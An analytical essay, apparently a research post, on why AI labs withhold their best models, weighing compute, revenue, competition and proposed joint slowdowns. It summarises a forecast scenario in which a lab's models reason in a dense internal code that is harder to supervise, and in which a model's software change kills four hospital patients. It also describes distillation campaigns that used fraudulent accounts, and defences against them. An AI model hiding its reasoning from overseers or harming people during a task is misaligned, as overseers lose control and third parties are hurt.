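Dean keeps the share of computing power for running AI researchers at 6% throughout 2027 because he thinks a larger share would give the lab plenty of researchers but too few chips for their experiments. Early in the year, 6% is enough to run about 300,000 copies, each thinking roughly 20 times as fast as a person. In his forecast, experiments are the main reason customers get less computing power.

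Research automation therefore indirectly increases a lab's demand for chips, because faster researchers produce more good ideas to test, which makes each experiment chip more useful. In Greenblatt's formula, a lab whose research labour doubles can also double its research computing before the value of an additional chip falls back to its original level. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research computing in proportion to its research labour, and that the extra chips account for much of its recent acceleration. He attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI itself, while METR estimates about 80%.

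The two estimates may differ less than they seem to. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made them more useful, then some of the progress from those chips is due to AI. But the distinction still matters, because a rival with the same AI and no money for more chips would speed up much less.

Experiments also seem to need more computing power over time. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computing power went into developing 36 pretraining improvements that Meta and DeepSeek used for two of their models. Among the improvements that took a lot of computing power, the amount needed doubled each year. OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, so a lab growing that fast could still run about twice as many of these large experiments each year without taking a bigger share from customers. If its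 computing power less than doubled each year, it would have to run fewer of them or take chips from other uses.

### Models that cost too much to sell widely

A lab could also keep a model internal because it is too expensive to run for millions of people. Dean expects the best model of early 2027 to have about 10 trillion parameters, or weights, which would take up 5 terabytes of memory even in a compressed format. An H100 GPU has about 90 gigabytes, so a lab would need 56 of them to hold one copy, at a cost of around $2.2 million on Dean's figures. It might run such a model for a few thousand employees and sell everyone else a distilled version.

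This explanation is plausible, but no lab appears to have given cost alone as its reason for keeping a model internal. Mythos Preview was expensive to use, but Anthropic said it limited access because of the risk of cyberattacks.

A high running cost is also a better reason to limit a model to a few customers than to withhold it entirely. Dean himself suggests that companies and institutions might pay a lot for access to some abilities before the general release. A model that saves a bank or a drug company millions of dollars can be worth selling even if hardly anyone else can afford it.

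Newer chips also lower the cost. By Dean's projections, five of the chips that Nvidia will sell in 2027 and 2028 could hold the same 10-trillion-parameter model for about $600,000. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, while its raw computing power grew 2.6 times. The same amount of raw computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much work by agents as a year earlier.

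Waiting for better chips may still take too long. R&D World reports that the research firm Gartner projects a trillion-parameter model will cost over 90% less to run in 2030 than it did in 2025, or about 37% less each year. At that rate, a model that costs twice what customers will pay becomes affordable after 18 months, and by then the lab will probably have replaced it. Better algorithms can lower the cost sooner. Dean expects them to shrink the leading lab's best model from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027, while it becomes far more capable. In his forecast, customers' share of computing power is lowest when the best model has become much cheaper to run, so serving cost can't be the main reason the lab withholds it.

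Lower running costs don't necessarily leave a lab with spare chips. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. One reason is agents, which Gartner expects to use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. A shortage makes each chip more valuable for research, but it also lets a lab charge customers more, which makes an expensive model easier to sell at a profit.

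## Revenue needs and investment commitments as pressure to release

A lab that moves chips from serving customers to research still has to pay for them. It usually committed to those chips years earlier, before it knew what its models would earn, and the money has to come from sales or investors. Having a better model on the market helps attract both, so these commitments push the lab to release its models soon after building them.

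Anthropic described its commitments in its S-1, the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by early November the company had promised to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure over the next two decades. That averages about $45 billion a year, not much more than the nearly $10 billion a quarter that Anthropic already spends on computing. But the payments probably won't be spread evenly, and Anthropic owes much of the money even if customers use its models very little.

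In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future sales under contract and had committed to spend at least $475 billion with cloud providers. Many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In its S-1 filing, Anthropic says it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, but also that it expects growth to slow. To reduce the mismatch, it offers businesses lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

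Other companies have borrowed money on the expectation that Anthropic will pay. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* a warning in the IPO filing that if Anthropic misses some obligations, it could default on others and lose access to computing power.

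Some commitments can be cancelled early. Anthropic rents xAI's data centres for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time.

### How much pressure Anthropic and OpenAI are under

OpenAI hasn't published accounts like Anthropic's, so its figures come from press reports.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
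|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year | $50 billion a year at the end of November |
| Recent growth | 47% in the third quarter | 50% in the third quarter, then none for two months |
| Latest quarterly operating loss | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Access to money | $146.6 billion in September, then an $81 billion share sale | Trouble closing a $20 billion funding round |

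The annual revenue figures are only roughly comparable. Anthropic's is its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four, while OpenAI's is its subscription income plus projected income from customers' use of its products. The $146.6 billion includes a credit line as well as cash and short-term investments.

Anthropic could easily afford to delay one model. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and had positive cash flow in the first half of the year. The third-quarter loss came mainly from $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than booking it years ahead, and from a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

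The share sale then raised $81 billion, more than planned. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, Anthropic had proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised $58 billion to $64 billion. The final price was $83 a share.

OpenAI has much less financial room. If it kept losing $13.5 billion a quarter, a $20 billion funding round would cover about four and a half months of losses. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that revenue was 20% below the company's target, largely because of GPT-6.2's disappointing debut. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in mid-November, so the model can explain only the last part of a two-month stall in revenue.

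OpenAI will be a good test of whether financial pressure forces labs to release their best models. Its revenue is flat, its losses are large, and Axios reported in November that it has models far more powerful than its public ones. If OpenAI still keeps those models internal for many months, it must value something else more than sales, such as safety or the models' usefulness for research.

### What Anthropic tells investors about delays

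Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and affect revenue growth. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), the company put off pretraining a new model for more than a month while it improved its defences against theft. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) adds that Anthropic didn't identify the model or say whether the release date moved.

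That delay wouldn't have widened the gap between internal and public models, because Anthropic's staff had to wait for the model too. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* similarly distinguishes pausing work on the next model from withdrawing the last one, as Anthropic had to do with Fable 5 in June. Withdrawing a public model widens the gap immediately, while pausing work on the next one tends to narrow it because the public can catch up.

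The filing also gives investors a reason to accept some lost sales. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its statement that Anthropic's models "increasingly perform our research". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A shareholder who believes that might prefer faster research to an extra quarter of sales from the newest model.

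Ordinary shareholders couldn't force Anthropic to release a model. A company controlled by Anthropic's seven founders holds 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a separate trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, generally chooses a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its work affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty could lead some investors to value the shares less.

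Investors can put pressure on Anthropic by selling their shares, which would make it more expensive for the company to raise money and reward staff. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* describes a scenario in which OpenAI releases a stronger chatbot first and analysts accuse Anthropic of being slow and too safe. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that investors should test whether the people who can pause a release would keep that authority after a missed revenue target. Anthropic has been listed for less than three weeks, so nobody knows yet whether they would.

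### What a three-month delay costs

Suppose a lab takes in $60 billion a year, which is between the current revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic, and a new model would add 20% to its sales. That is an extra $12 billion a year, or $1 billion a month, so delaying the release by three months would cost the lab about $3 billion in revenue.

The lab would save a little by not serving those customers. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving its customers in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents for each dollar of its $16.3 billion in revenue. At that rate, the delay would cost the lab about $2.6 billion after those savings.

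A slow start to sales wouldn't make a three-month delay much less costly if the next model still came out on time, because the model would lose its last three months on the market, when it would have the most customers.

The 20% also has to allow for price cuts, because a new model can be cheaper than the one it replaces. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts in new model versions, together with contract discounts, lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If customers don't use a cheaper model much more than the old one, releasing it could reduce revenue.

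A lab that delayed every model by three months would lose revenue every quarter. If all of Anthropic's growth came from better models, the policy would delay that growth by three months too. In the third quarter it would have taken in the second quarter's $11.6 billion instead of $17.0 billion, a loss of $5.4 billion. The real loss would be smaller, because some of the growth came from businesses finding more uses for models they already had. But the estimate also leaves out any customers who would move to a rival's newer model.

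### What three months of exclusive use might be worth

The gain from exclusive use is much harder to estimate than the lost sales. Suppose the lab progresses at twice the old pace and an equally good rival without the model progresses at 1.5 times the old pace, as with Agent-2 in the AI 2027 scenario. In three months, the lab gains a month and a half of old-pace progress on the rival, which the lab could make in a little over three weeks at its new speed.

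For that to be worth $3 billion, each extra week of lead would have to earn the lab about $900 million. That is about 80% of the $1.15 billion or so the lab takes in each week from all its customers. It's hard to see how a lab would earn that much from a few weeks' lead in an ordinary market.

The answer changes if research speeds up a lot. At the speeds the scenario gives for August 2027, three months would put the leading lab further ahead of an otherwise equal rival by almost two years of progress at the old pace, and $3 billion would be a small price for that lead.

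Investors' expectations could also outweigh the lost sales. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annual revenue. At the same multiple, a lab with $60 billion of revenue would be worth about $1.3 trillion, so losing $3 billion in sales would equal about 0.2% of its value. Its owners should accept the delay if they expect a few weeks' extra lead to raise the company's value by more than that.

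But they could lose far more than $3 billion if investors misread the delay and decided that the missing $12 billion a year would never arrive. The same multiple would then take about $265 billion off the company's value. Investors do react strongly to revenue news. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a fall in AI companies' shares in October after a report about OpenAI's sales.

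Outsiders don't know how much revenue a typical new model adds, though the labs can make a fair estimate from their own sales. Outsiders also don't know how much more the newest internal model speeds up research than the best public one does. Nobody, including the labs, knows what a week's lead will be worth in two years. An executive could reasonably put it at hundreds of billions of dollars if they expect the first lab to automate research to win the whole market, or close to nothing if they expect rivals to catch up.

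### Whether sales depend on the best model

Anthropic's 2026 results are evidence that customers will pay a lab much more even if they don't get its best model. The financial argument for prompt release assumes they won't. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, though the public had a Mythos-class model for only three days of that quarter. In the third quarter, the public had one from the first day, but revenue growth slowed to 47%, and the increase in dollars fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

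Anthropic's public models, which included Opus 4.8 by June, were good enough for sales to more than double in the second quarter. Sales might have grown even faster if the company had released Mythos Preview to everyone. Most of the new demand probably came from existing customers. By the end of September, customers who had been with the company for a year were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier.

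Holding back Mythos Preview may even have helped Anthropic. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* expresses some sympathy for cynics who see the company's warnings about its models as marketing, since Anthropic sold a version of the supposedly dangerous model two months later. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, thought at the time that the decision could pay off in the long run. Investors valued Anthropic at about $380 billion then, and at roughly four times as much in November. The restricted release explains little of that increase, but it clearly didn't deter investors.

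Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter suggests that customers care how a lab's public models compare with its rivals'. Mowshowitz thinks growth slowed partly because Anthropic's models had become less useful relative to those of its rivals. Customers disliked several versions of Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that businesses use less AI in the summer. A lab can therefore keep a better model internal without hurting its sales much, as long as its public models remain competitive.

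A lab whose public model falls behind doesn't lose its customers immediately. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that half of a benchmark lead disappears in 6 to 12 months, while the cost of switching suppliers remains. Businesses have built Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into the systems they use to test and release software, so replacing it takes more than choosing another model. A lab with such customers can delay a release longer than one whose users can switch by opening another app.

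### Selling something other than the best model

A lab can earn money from its best model without releasing it to the public. It could sell a smaller, distilled version, offer the full model to a few customers at a high price, or use the model internally and sell only the finished work. The table applies these options to the lab in the example above over three months, using invented sales figures to show how the costs compare.

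| What the lab sells | Extra revenue | Cost of keeping the best model back |
|---|---|---|
| The best model, to everyone | $3.0 billion | None |
| A distilled version that earns three-quarters as much | $2.25 billion | $0.75 billion |
| The best model, to 250 customers paying an extra $2 million a month each | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Finished work, in 50 projects at $10 million each | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
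| Nothing new | None | $3.0 billion |

#### Distilled versions

A lab that wants to keep its best model internal loses the least revenue by selling a distilled version, and it can do this with every new generation. If each generation improves the internal model by ten points on some test and the public model by eight, the public model will be ten points behind after five generations. It will also have improved by 40 points, so the lab's sales will probably have grown along with the gap.

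Selling distilled models doesn't by itself widen the gap. If each distilled model were always two points weaker than the model that trained it, the gap would stay at two points. It widens only if the lab holds back more with each generation, perhaps because its rivals don't force it to offer more or because large models become harder to compress. dprkay found a small shortfall in Anthropic's public models, but the finding rests on only two dates, so it can't show whether the shortfall is growing.

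A shortage of chips makes a distilled model more attractive, because the lab can serve more customers with the same hardware. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes computing capacity that Anthropic has contracted for from capacity that is powered and running. If data centres open late, the company may have to limit how much customers use its models. In the meantime, it could sell more usage of a small model than of a large one.

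#### A few customers at high prices

A lab could also sell its best model only to the customers who value it most. About 250 of Anthropic's customers had each spent at least $10 million with it over the previous year. A similar number of organisations had access to Mythos Preview by June, so the company has already managed a restricted release on that scale.

The lab would find it harder to earn as much from these 250 customers as from a general release. To replace the $12 billion a year in the example, each would have to pay an extra $48 million. Some banks and drug companies might think the model was worth it, but many customers that spend $10 million would not. The lab would also have to trust the customers not to share the model's outputs with its rivals.

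With this option, the public's model can fall far behind even while the lab earns money from its best one. Whether the gap counts as small or large depends on who can get access. A drug company with a contract would have the latest model, while a university lab or a small business would have the older one.

#### Finished work

A lab can keep its best model private and still earn revenue by selling finished work. It might find the flaws in a bank's software, or move a company's code to a new system, without letting the customer query the model. A rival would learn much less from buying the finished code than from asking the model millions of questions of its choice.

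Selling finished work isn't yet a large business. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Finished work also requires people who understand each customer's problem and can take responsibility for the result. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues thought labs know too little about other industries to do this well. But better agents could reduce the need for those people, so selling finished work may become more attractive as models improve.

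OpenAI has income that doesn't depend closely on selling its best model. When asked about its flat revenue, the company pointed to its advertising and cybersecurity businesses (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). Advertising revenue depends mainly on how many people use ChatGPT and for how long, and a cheap model may be enough to keep most of those users.

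### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is under less financial pressure than either company because its parent, Alphabet, makes most of its money from advertising. SAN reports that Google spends up to 15% of its revenue on research and development. Anthropic spends almost all of its revenue on research and development, according to the same report, and expects that share to fall to 65% in the coming years. A three-month delay to a Gemini model would hardly affect Alphabet's ability to pay for data centres.

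Google also makes money when a rival's models sell well. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud service. If DeepMind kept its best model internal and some customers chose Claude instead, Google would still receive part of what they spent, through Anthropic's payments for computing.

Google could also use a strong internal model to improve its own products. The model could choose advertisements or write the code behind Google's search engine, even if outsiders couldn't query it. Acharya and Delaney point out that Google already keeps one coding assistant for its own staff. OpenAI and Anthropic have fewer established products to improve in this way.

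Alphabet still has reasons to release good models. People who get better answers from ChatGPT may stop using Google's search engine, and businesses that want AI may choose another cloud provider. These losses would probably take years to threaten its finances, whereas OpenAI needs more money within months.

If the need for revenue keeps release lags short, Google's should be longer than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Outsiders can't check this yet. Anthropic has published the date its staff got Mythos Preview, but no comparable date is public for a Gemini model.

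## How a lab's lead over its rivals affects what it releases

A lab can keep its best model internal for longer and still have a competitive public one if it is further ahead and its rivals release their own models more slowly.

### How long a leader can wait

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, combines the two. Let D be the leader's lead, so that the closest rival gets an equally good internal model D months after the leader does. (D no longer stands for the value of denying rivals a model.) Let K be the rival's release lag and L the leader's own. The rival starts selling its equally good model D + K months after the leader's staff first got theirs. The leader therefore has the best public model, or ties for it, as long as

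L ≤ D + K.

Suppose a lab is two months ahead of its rival, and the rival releases each model to customers two months after its own staff get it. If the leader's staff get a new model on 1 January, the rival's staff get an equally good one on 1 March and its customers get it on 1 May. If the leader waits until 1 June to release its model, the rival has the best model on the market for a month.

| Leader's lead (D) | Rival's release lag (K) | Longest the leader can wait |
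|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 2 months | None | 2 months |
| 6 months | 2 months | 8 months |

In the second row, the leader is as far ahead as in the first but has half as long to wait, because its rival releases immediately.

A single lab that releases its models immediately limits how long every lab ahead of it can delay a release, and it may limit the leader more than a stronger rival does. Suppose one competitor is a month behind the leader and takes four months to release a model, while another is three months behind and releases immediately. The first will have a model as good as the leader's on sale after five months and the second after three, so the leader can wait only three months.

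Delays at competing labs can also lengthen together. If the rival in the first row starts waiting four months instead of two, the leader can wait six instead of four. Both labs keep their places in the market, and the public gets their models two months later. The labs don't have to agree on this, because each can notice that the other isn't rushing to release.

Competition can push labs to release models sooner, but the leading lab can still hold its models back longer than its rival. Suppose the leader is two months ahead and waits six months to release each model, while the rival waits four, so equally good models come out at the same time. If the rival cuts its delay to three months, it can win customers by selling the best model for a month. The leader then has to shorten its own delay, and this can continue until the rival is releasing models as fast as it can prepare them. If preparation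 takes a month, the leader can still wait three months because of its two-month lead.

A real lab doesn't know D or K, which should make it more cautious. If D + K is equally likely to be anything from two to six months, a lab that waits three months has a 25% chance of being too late, and one that waits four has a 50% chance.

A lab may lose few customers if its public model is second for a few weeks, because switching takes time. But Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reports that several large companies avoid long commitments to any one model so that they can switch when another lab moves ahead. The more customers do this, the more business a lab risks losing when it lets its public models fall behind a rival's.

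### How far apart the labs are

The leading American labs' public models are usually only weeks apart in capability. On Epoch AI's general index, five major models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released between 5 February and 16 April 2026 all scored between 155 and 157. The uncertainty in each score is larger than the differences between the scores. After Google released Gemini 3 Pro a few months earlier, OpenAI took 23 days to match its score and Anthropic took 79. Meta's Muse Spark came out in April with about the same score as Claude Opus 4.6, which was then two months old.

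Other competitors are further behind.

| Comparison of public models | Period | Typical distance |
|---|---|---|
| Top American labs with one another | November 2025 to April 2026 | About 2 to 11 weeks |
| Best open-weight models with best closed models | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Best Chinese models with best American models | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

The first row is a rough reading of individual scores. Epoch AI calculated the averages in the other two rows, which overlap because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The Chinese average is higher partly because it includes the early years, when the distance was sometimes much greater.

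SemiAnalysis also finds that followers are catching up faster. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first model in what it calls the "reasoning" era. They took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2, the two models that mark the start of the current era of AI agents in its analysis. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which a lab jumps ahead with a new method and the others then work out what it did.

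Benchmarks probably make trailing labs look closer to the leader than they are. SemiAnalysis points out that developers can train a model on tasks that resemble public tests, and its staff still prefer Fable 5 to Kimi K3, an open-weight model that may score higher. In an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on an online forum, open-weight models trailed by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on tests with private questions.

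#### Why public scores can hide an internal lead

All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. They measure the time between the two labs' releases, which in the model above is

public lead = D + K − L.

If two labs take equally long to release their models, the leader's lead in public releases equals its real lead. If the leader takes longer, its lead looks smaller than it is. For example, a lab that is three months ahead but takes 3.5 months to release a model, while its rival takes one month, will appear to be only about two weeks ahead.

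Something like this may have happened in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, scored 158, while Anthropic's newest public model, Opus 4.7, scored 156. Anthropic looked slightly behind, even though its staff had been using Mythos Preview for two months. OpenAI may also have had a better internal model, so the public scores don't show which lab was ahead.

We can still put a rough upper limit on how long Anthropic could wait. By 21 August, SemiAnalysis thought experts could reasonably disagree about whether Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the best closed model. If GPT-5.6 was about as good as Mythos Preview, OpenAI was selling an equivalent model within six months of Anthropic's staff getting Mythos Preview. In that case, D + K was at most six months, and Anthropic used about three and a half of those months before releasing Fable 5.

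### What rivals gain from a release

A lab that is far enough ahead of its rivals to delay releasing a model has some reason to do so, because rivals can learn from the model once it is public. They can train on its outputs, use it in their own research, and see that something they doubted is possible.

Distillation is the best-documented way for rivals to learn from a released model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said competitors could gain capabilities this way in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which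 named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy.

A rival that depends entirely on distillation can't force the leader to release sooner, however fast it works, because it can start only when the leader's model becomes public. If it then needs three months to collect the model's answers and train on them, it will be at least three months behind the public model, whether the leader waited two months or ten. Only labs that can reach the same level by themselves limit how long the leader can wait. The closest American rivals clearly can, and the agencies' advisory doesn't accuse them of distilling one another's models.

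Labs can also make distillation harder without withholding a model. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that new defences cut the amount of data distillers collected by 90–99%. With that reduction, a campaign the size of the one Anthropic described in February would still collect between 160,000 and 1.6 million exchanges. Distillers will presumably look for ways around the defences, so the reduction may not last, but as long as it does, labs have less reason to keep a model internal for fear of distillation.

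#### Ideas that leak anyway

Withholding a model protects a lab's ideas only if rivals wouldn't otherwise get them. Researchers take what they know with them when they change employers. John Schulman, for example, helped found OpenAI, later worked at Anthropic and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Researchers at different labs also read the same papers and run into the same problems, so they often try similar solutions at about the same time.

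The history of reasoning models supports both sides. According to SemiAnalysis, every major lab was publishing research by mid-2024 on letting models do more computing before they answer. Yet when OpenAI launched o1-preview that September, about ten months after o1's forerunner existed, no rival had released a similar model. DeepSeek released R1 just over four months later, and an improved R1 had matched o1-preview by May 2025. Rivals seem to have known the general idea before OpenAI's release, but the release probably showed them that it was worth a large investment.

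A lab can show rivals what is possible without releasing a model. When Anthropic published Mythos Preview's test results in April, every competitor learned that such a model was possible, though most couldn't distil it. OpenAI did much the same when it announced its olympiad result. A lab that mainly wanted to keep rivals from catching up would have said nothing, so these announcements suggest that the labs valued publicity, outside scrutiny or warning others more than secrecy.

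Withholding a model protects the model itself better than the ideas behind it. A researcher who moves to another lab can take an idea, but not millions of the old lab's model outputs or a working AI research assistant. As AI does more of the research, the assistant may become worth more to a rival than the idea. The leading lab would then have more to lose from a release, even if its methods leaked as quickly as they do now.

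### One leader or several close competitors

In AI 2027, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. If its closest rival took two months to release a model, OpenBrain could wait five to eleven months and still have the best public model, which helps explain how it can keep Agent-2 internal.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) keeps the same timeline but gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each a month behind. It adds them because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. DeepCent, the leading Chinese lab, is more than six months behind. If the American rivals also release models two months after developing them, OpenBrain could hold back a model for only three months before a rival released a comparable one.

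In May and June 2027, executives at the companies argue about whether to release their models. Some want more time to fix the models and would rather use scarce chips for research than for running their most expensive model for customers. Others say that the first company to release will win revenue and investment, which the companies need to keep building data centres. The second group wins, and customers get agents that can automate much of software engineering and other remote work. In the original story, the public gets nothing new from OpenBrain between January and July.

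But the pressure doesn't last. NeuroMorph withdraws its model after a software change made by the model causes four deaths in a hospital, and in July and August NeuroMorph and Elaris both use their next models internally. Meanwhile, OpenBrain pulls further ahead, partly because it was the first to let its models reason in a dense internal code instead of readable text, which makes them more efficient but harder to supervise. Elaris avoids the method at first and falls behind.

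The scenario shows that forecasters who expect labs to withhold models when one lab is far ahead also find release plausible when several are close. It isn't evidence that companies will behave this way, and it also changes other assumptions, such as how well the government reacts. The public leads measured in early 2026 look much more like a close race than like one lab being far ahead.

### Whether automation would stretch the lead

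Research automation could help the leader most or speed up every lab about equally. The table shows how each case would affect a leader that starts two months ahead of a rival whose release lag is two months. The last column shows the largest capability gap the leader could have between its internal and public models while still selling the best model on the market.

| Effect of automation | Lead (D) | Longest wait (D + K) | Largest gap, in old-pace months |
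|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 months | 4 months | 4 |
| Both labs go twice as fast from the same day | 1 month | 3 months | 6 |
| The rival doubles its speed two months after the leader | 2 months | 4 months | 8 |
| The leader goes twice as fast and the rival 1.5 times as fast, for six months | 3.3 months | 5.3 months | 10.7 |

In the second row, the labs get the same help at the same time, perhaps from public models. The leader is still ahead by what used to be two months of work, but its rival can now do that work in one month, so the leader has to release sooner. In the third row, each lab depends on its own internal models, so the rival gets each improvement later than the leader. In the fourth, the leader's tools stay better than the rival's, and its lead grows for as long as they do.

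The gap can widen in all three cases, even the one where the leader has less time to wait. Faster research lets the leader make more progress during the rival's two-month release lag. If automation also halved that lag, the largest gap in the second row would return to four months of progress at the old pace.

The evidence so far fits the second and third rows better than the fourth. METR dates the start of Anthropic's acceleration to October 2025, but six months later Anthropic's public models were level with or slightly behind its rivals'. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to help build its successors "across the industry". Much of the early speed-up also seems to have come from models that anyone could buy.

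That could change as internal models do more of the research. The first sign would probably be a lab that released models later than its rivals and still had the best one each time, which a lab with a shrinking lead couldn't do for long.

### Proposals to slow down together

A lab risks losing customers if it delays its models alone, but not if all the labs delay together. Labs face the same problem when they consider slowing their research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking an agreement that would benefit both. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that competition keeps any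 one company or country from slowing down by itself.

On 12 September, Amodei published a plan for labs to slow progress together. Within nine hours, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed its general direction, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had already said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed (quoted in *Pacing consensus*, Sloan, 2026).

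Whether a joint slowdown would narrow or widen the gap between internal and public models depends on whether the labs slow research or releases. Suppose each lab releases its models after two months and does research at twice the old pace, so its public models are behind its internal ones by four months of progress at the old pace. If the labs agree to return to the old pace, the gap falls to two months of such progress. If they keep researching at full speed but agree to wait another two months before each release, it rises to eight. Either agreement would delay the public's access to better models, the first by slowing their improvement and the second by holding each one back longer.

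Amodei's proposals are mainly of the first kind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would limit how fast AI can improve itself. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), he wants labs to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to develop the next one.

That wait would shorten the time in which only the lab can do research with its newest model. If the rule had barred Anthropic's staff from using Mythos Preview to build its successor for 60 to 90 days after they got it in February, they could have started between 25 April and 25 May, only 15 to 45 days before Fable 5 came out. But the proposal as reported doesn't require a lab to release the model during the wait, so a lab could follow the rule and still keep the model internal for a year. Patel's version would prevent that by requiring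 90 days of public access first.

#### Labs outside the agreement

A joint delay can last only until an outside lab catches up. Amodei accepts this for research, writing that the slowdown would be limited by "the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes", chiefly China's. The same limit applies to releases. If American labs are seven months ahead of a Chinese lab that releases its models immediately, they can all delay their own releases by up to seven months before the Chinese lab has the best public model.

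The actual limit could be longer. Some companies won't use Chinese models, whatever their scores. If Chinese labs depend on distillation as heavily as the American agencies believe, they would also fall further behind once American labs stopped releasing new models to copy. They may depend on it less, since a lab also needs strong researchers and a lot of computing power to turn another model's answers into a competitive model.

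Open-weight developers are among the labs most likely to release a model at once, so they also limit how long the leaders can wait. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, quoted in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), accused Amodei of making a case for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic. Whatever Amodei's motives, a rule that kept open-weight models off the market would give the leaders more time before they had to release.

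#### Whether anyone has held back

In August 2026, some observers thought the labs were already slowing down together. OpenAI had just said it would slow development of Astra because of cybersecurity concerns. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the situation to a motor race under a yellow flag, when nobody may overtake, though he noted that the labs had no formal agreement. But Anthropic released Fable 5.1 less than two weeks after the article, and OpenAI released Astra in September.

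The September endorsements haven't visibly slowed releases either. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new flagship models in November. They may still have kept their word, since Amodei had said that pacing didn't mean halting training, and the labs could have slowed work on models that outsiders haven't seen.

An agreement on release dates would be harder to make. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, probably because competition law restricts what rivals can agree about their products. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) also lists competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said their proposals would otherwise look like an attempt to get rules that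 favoured them.

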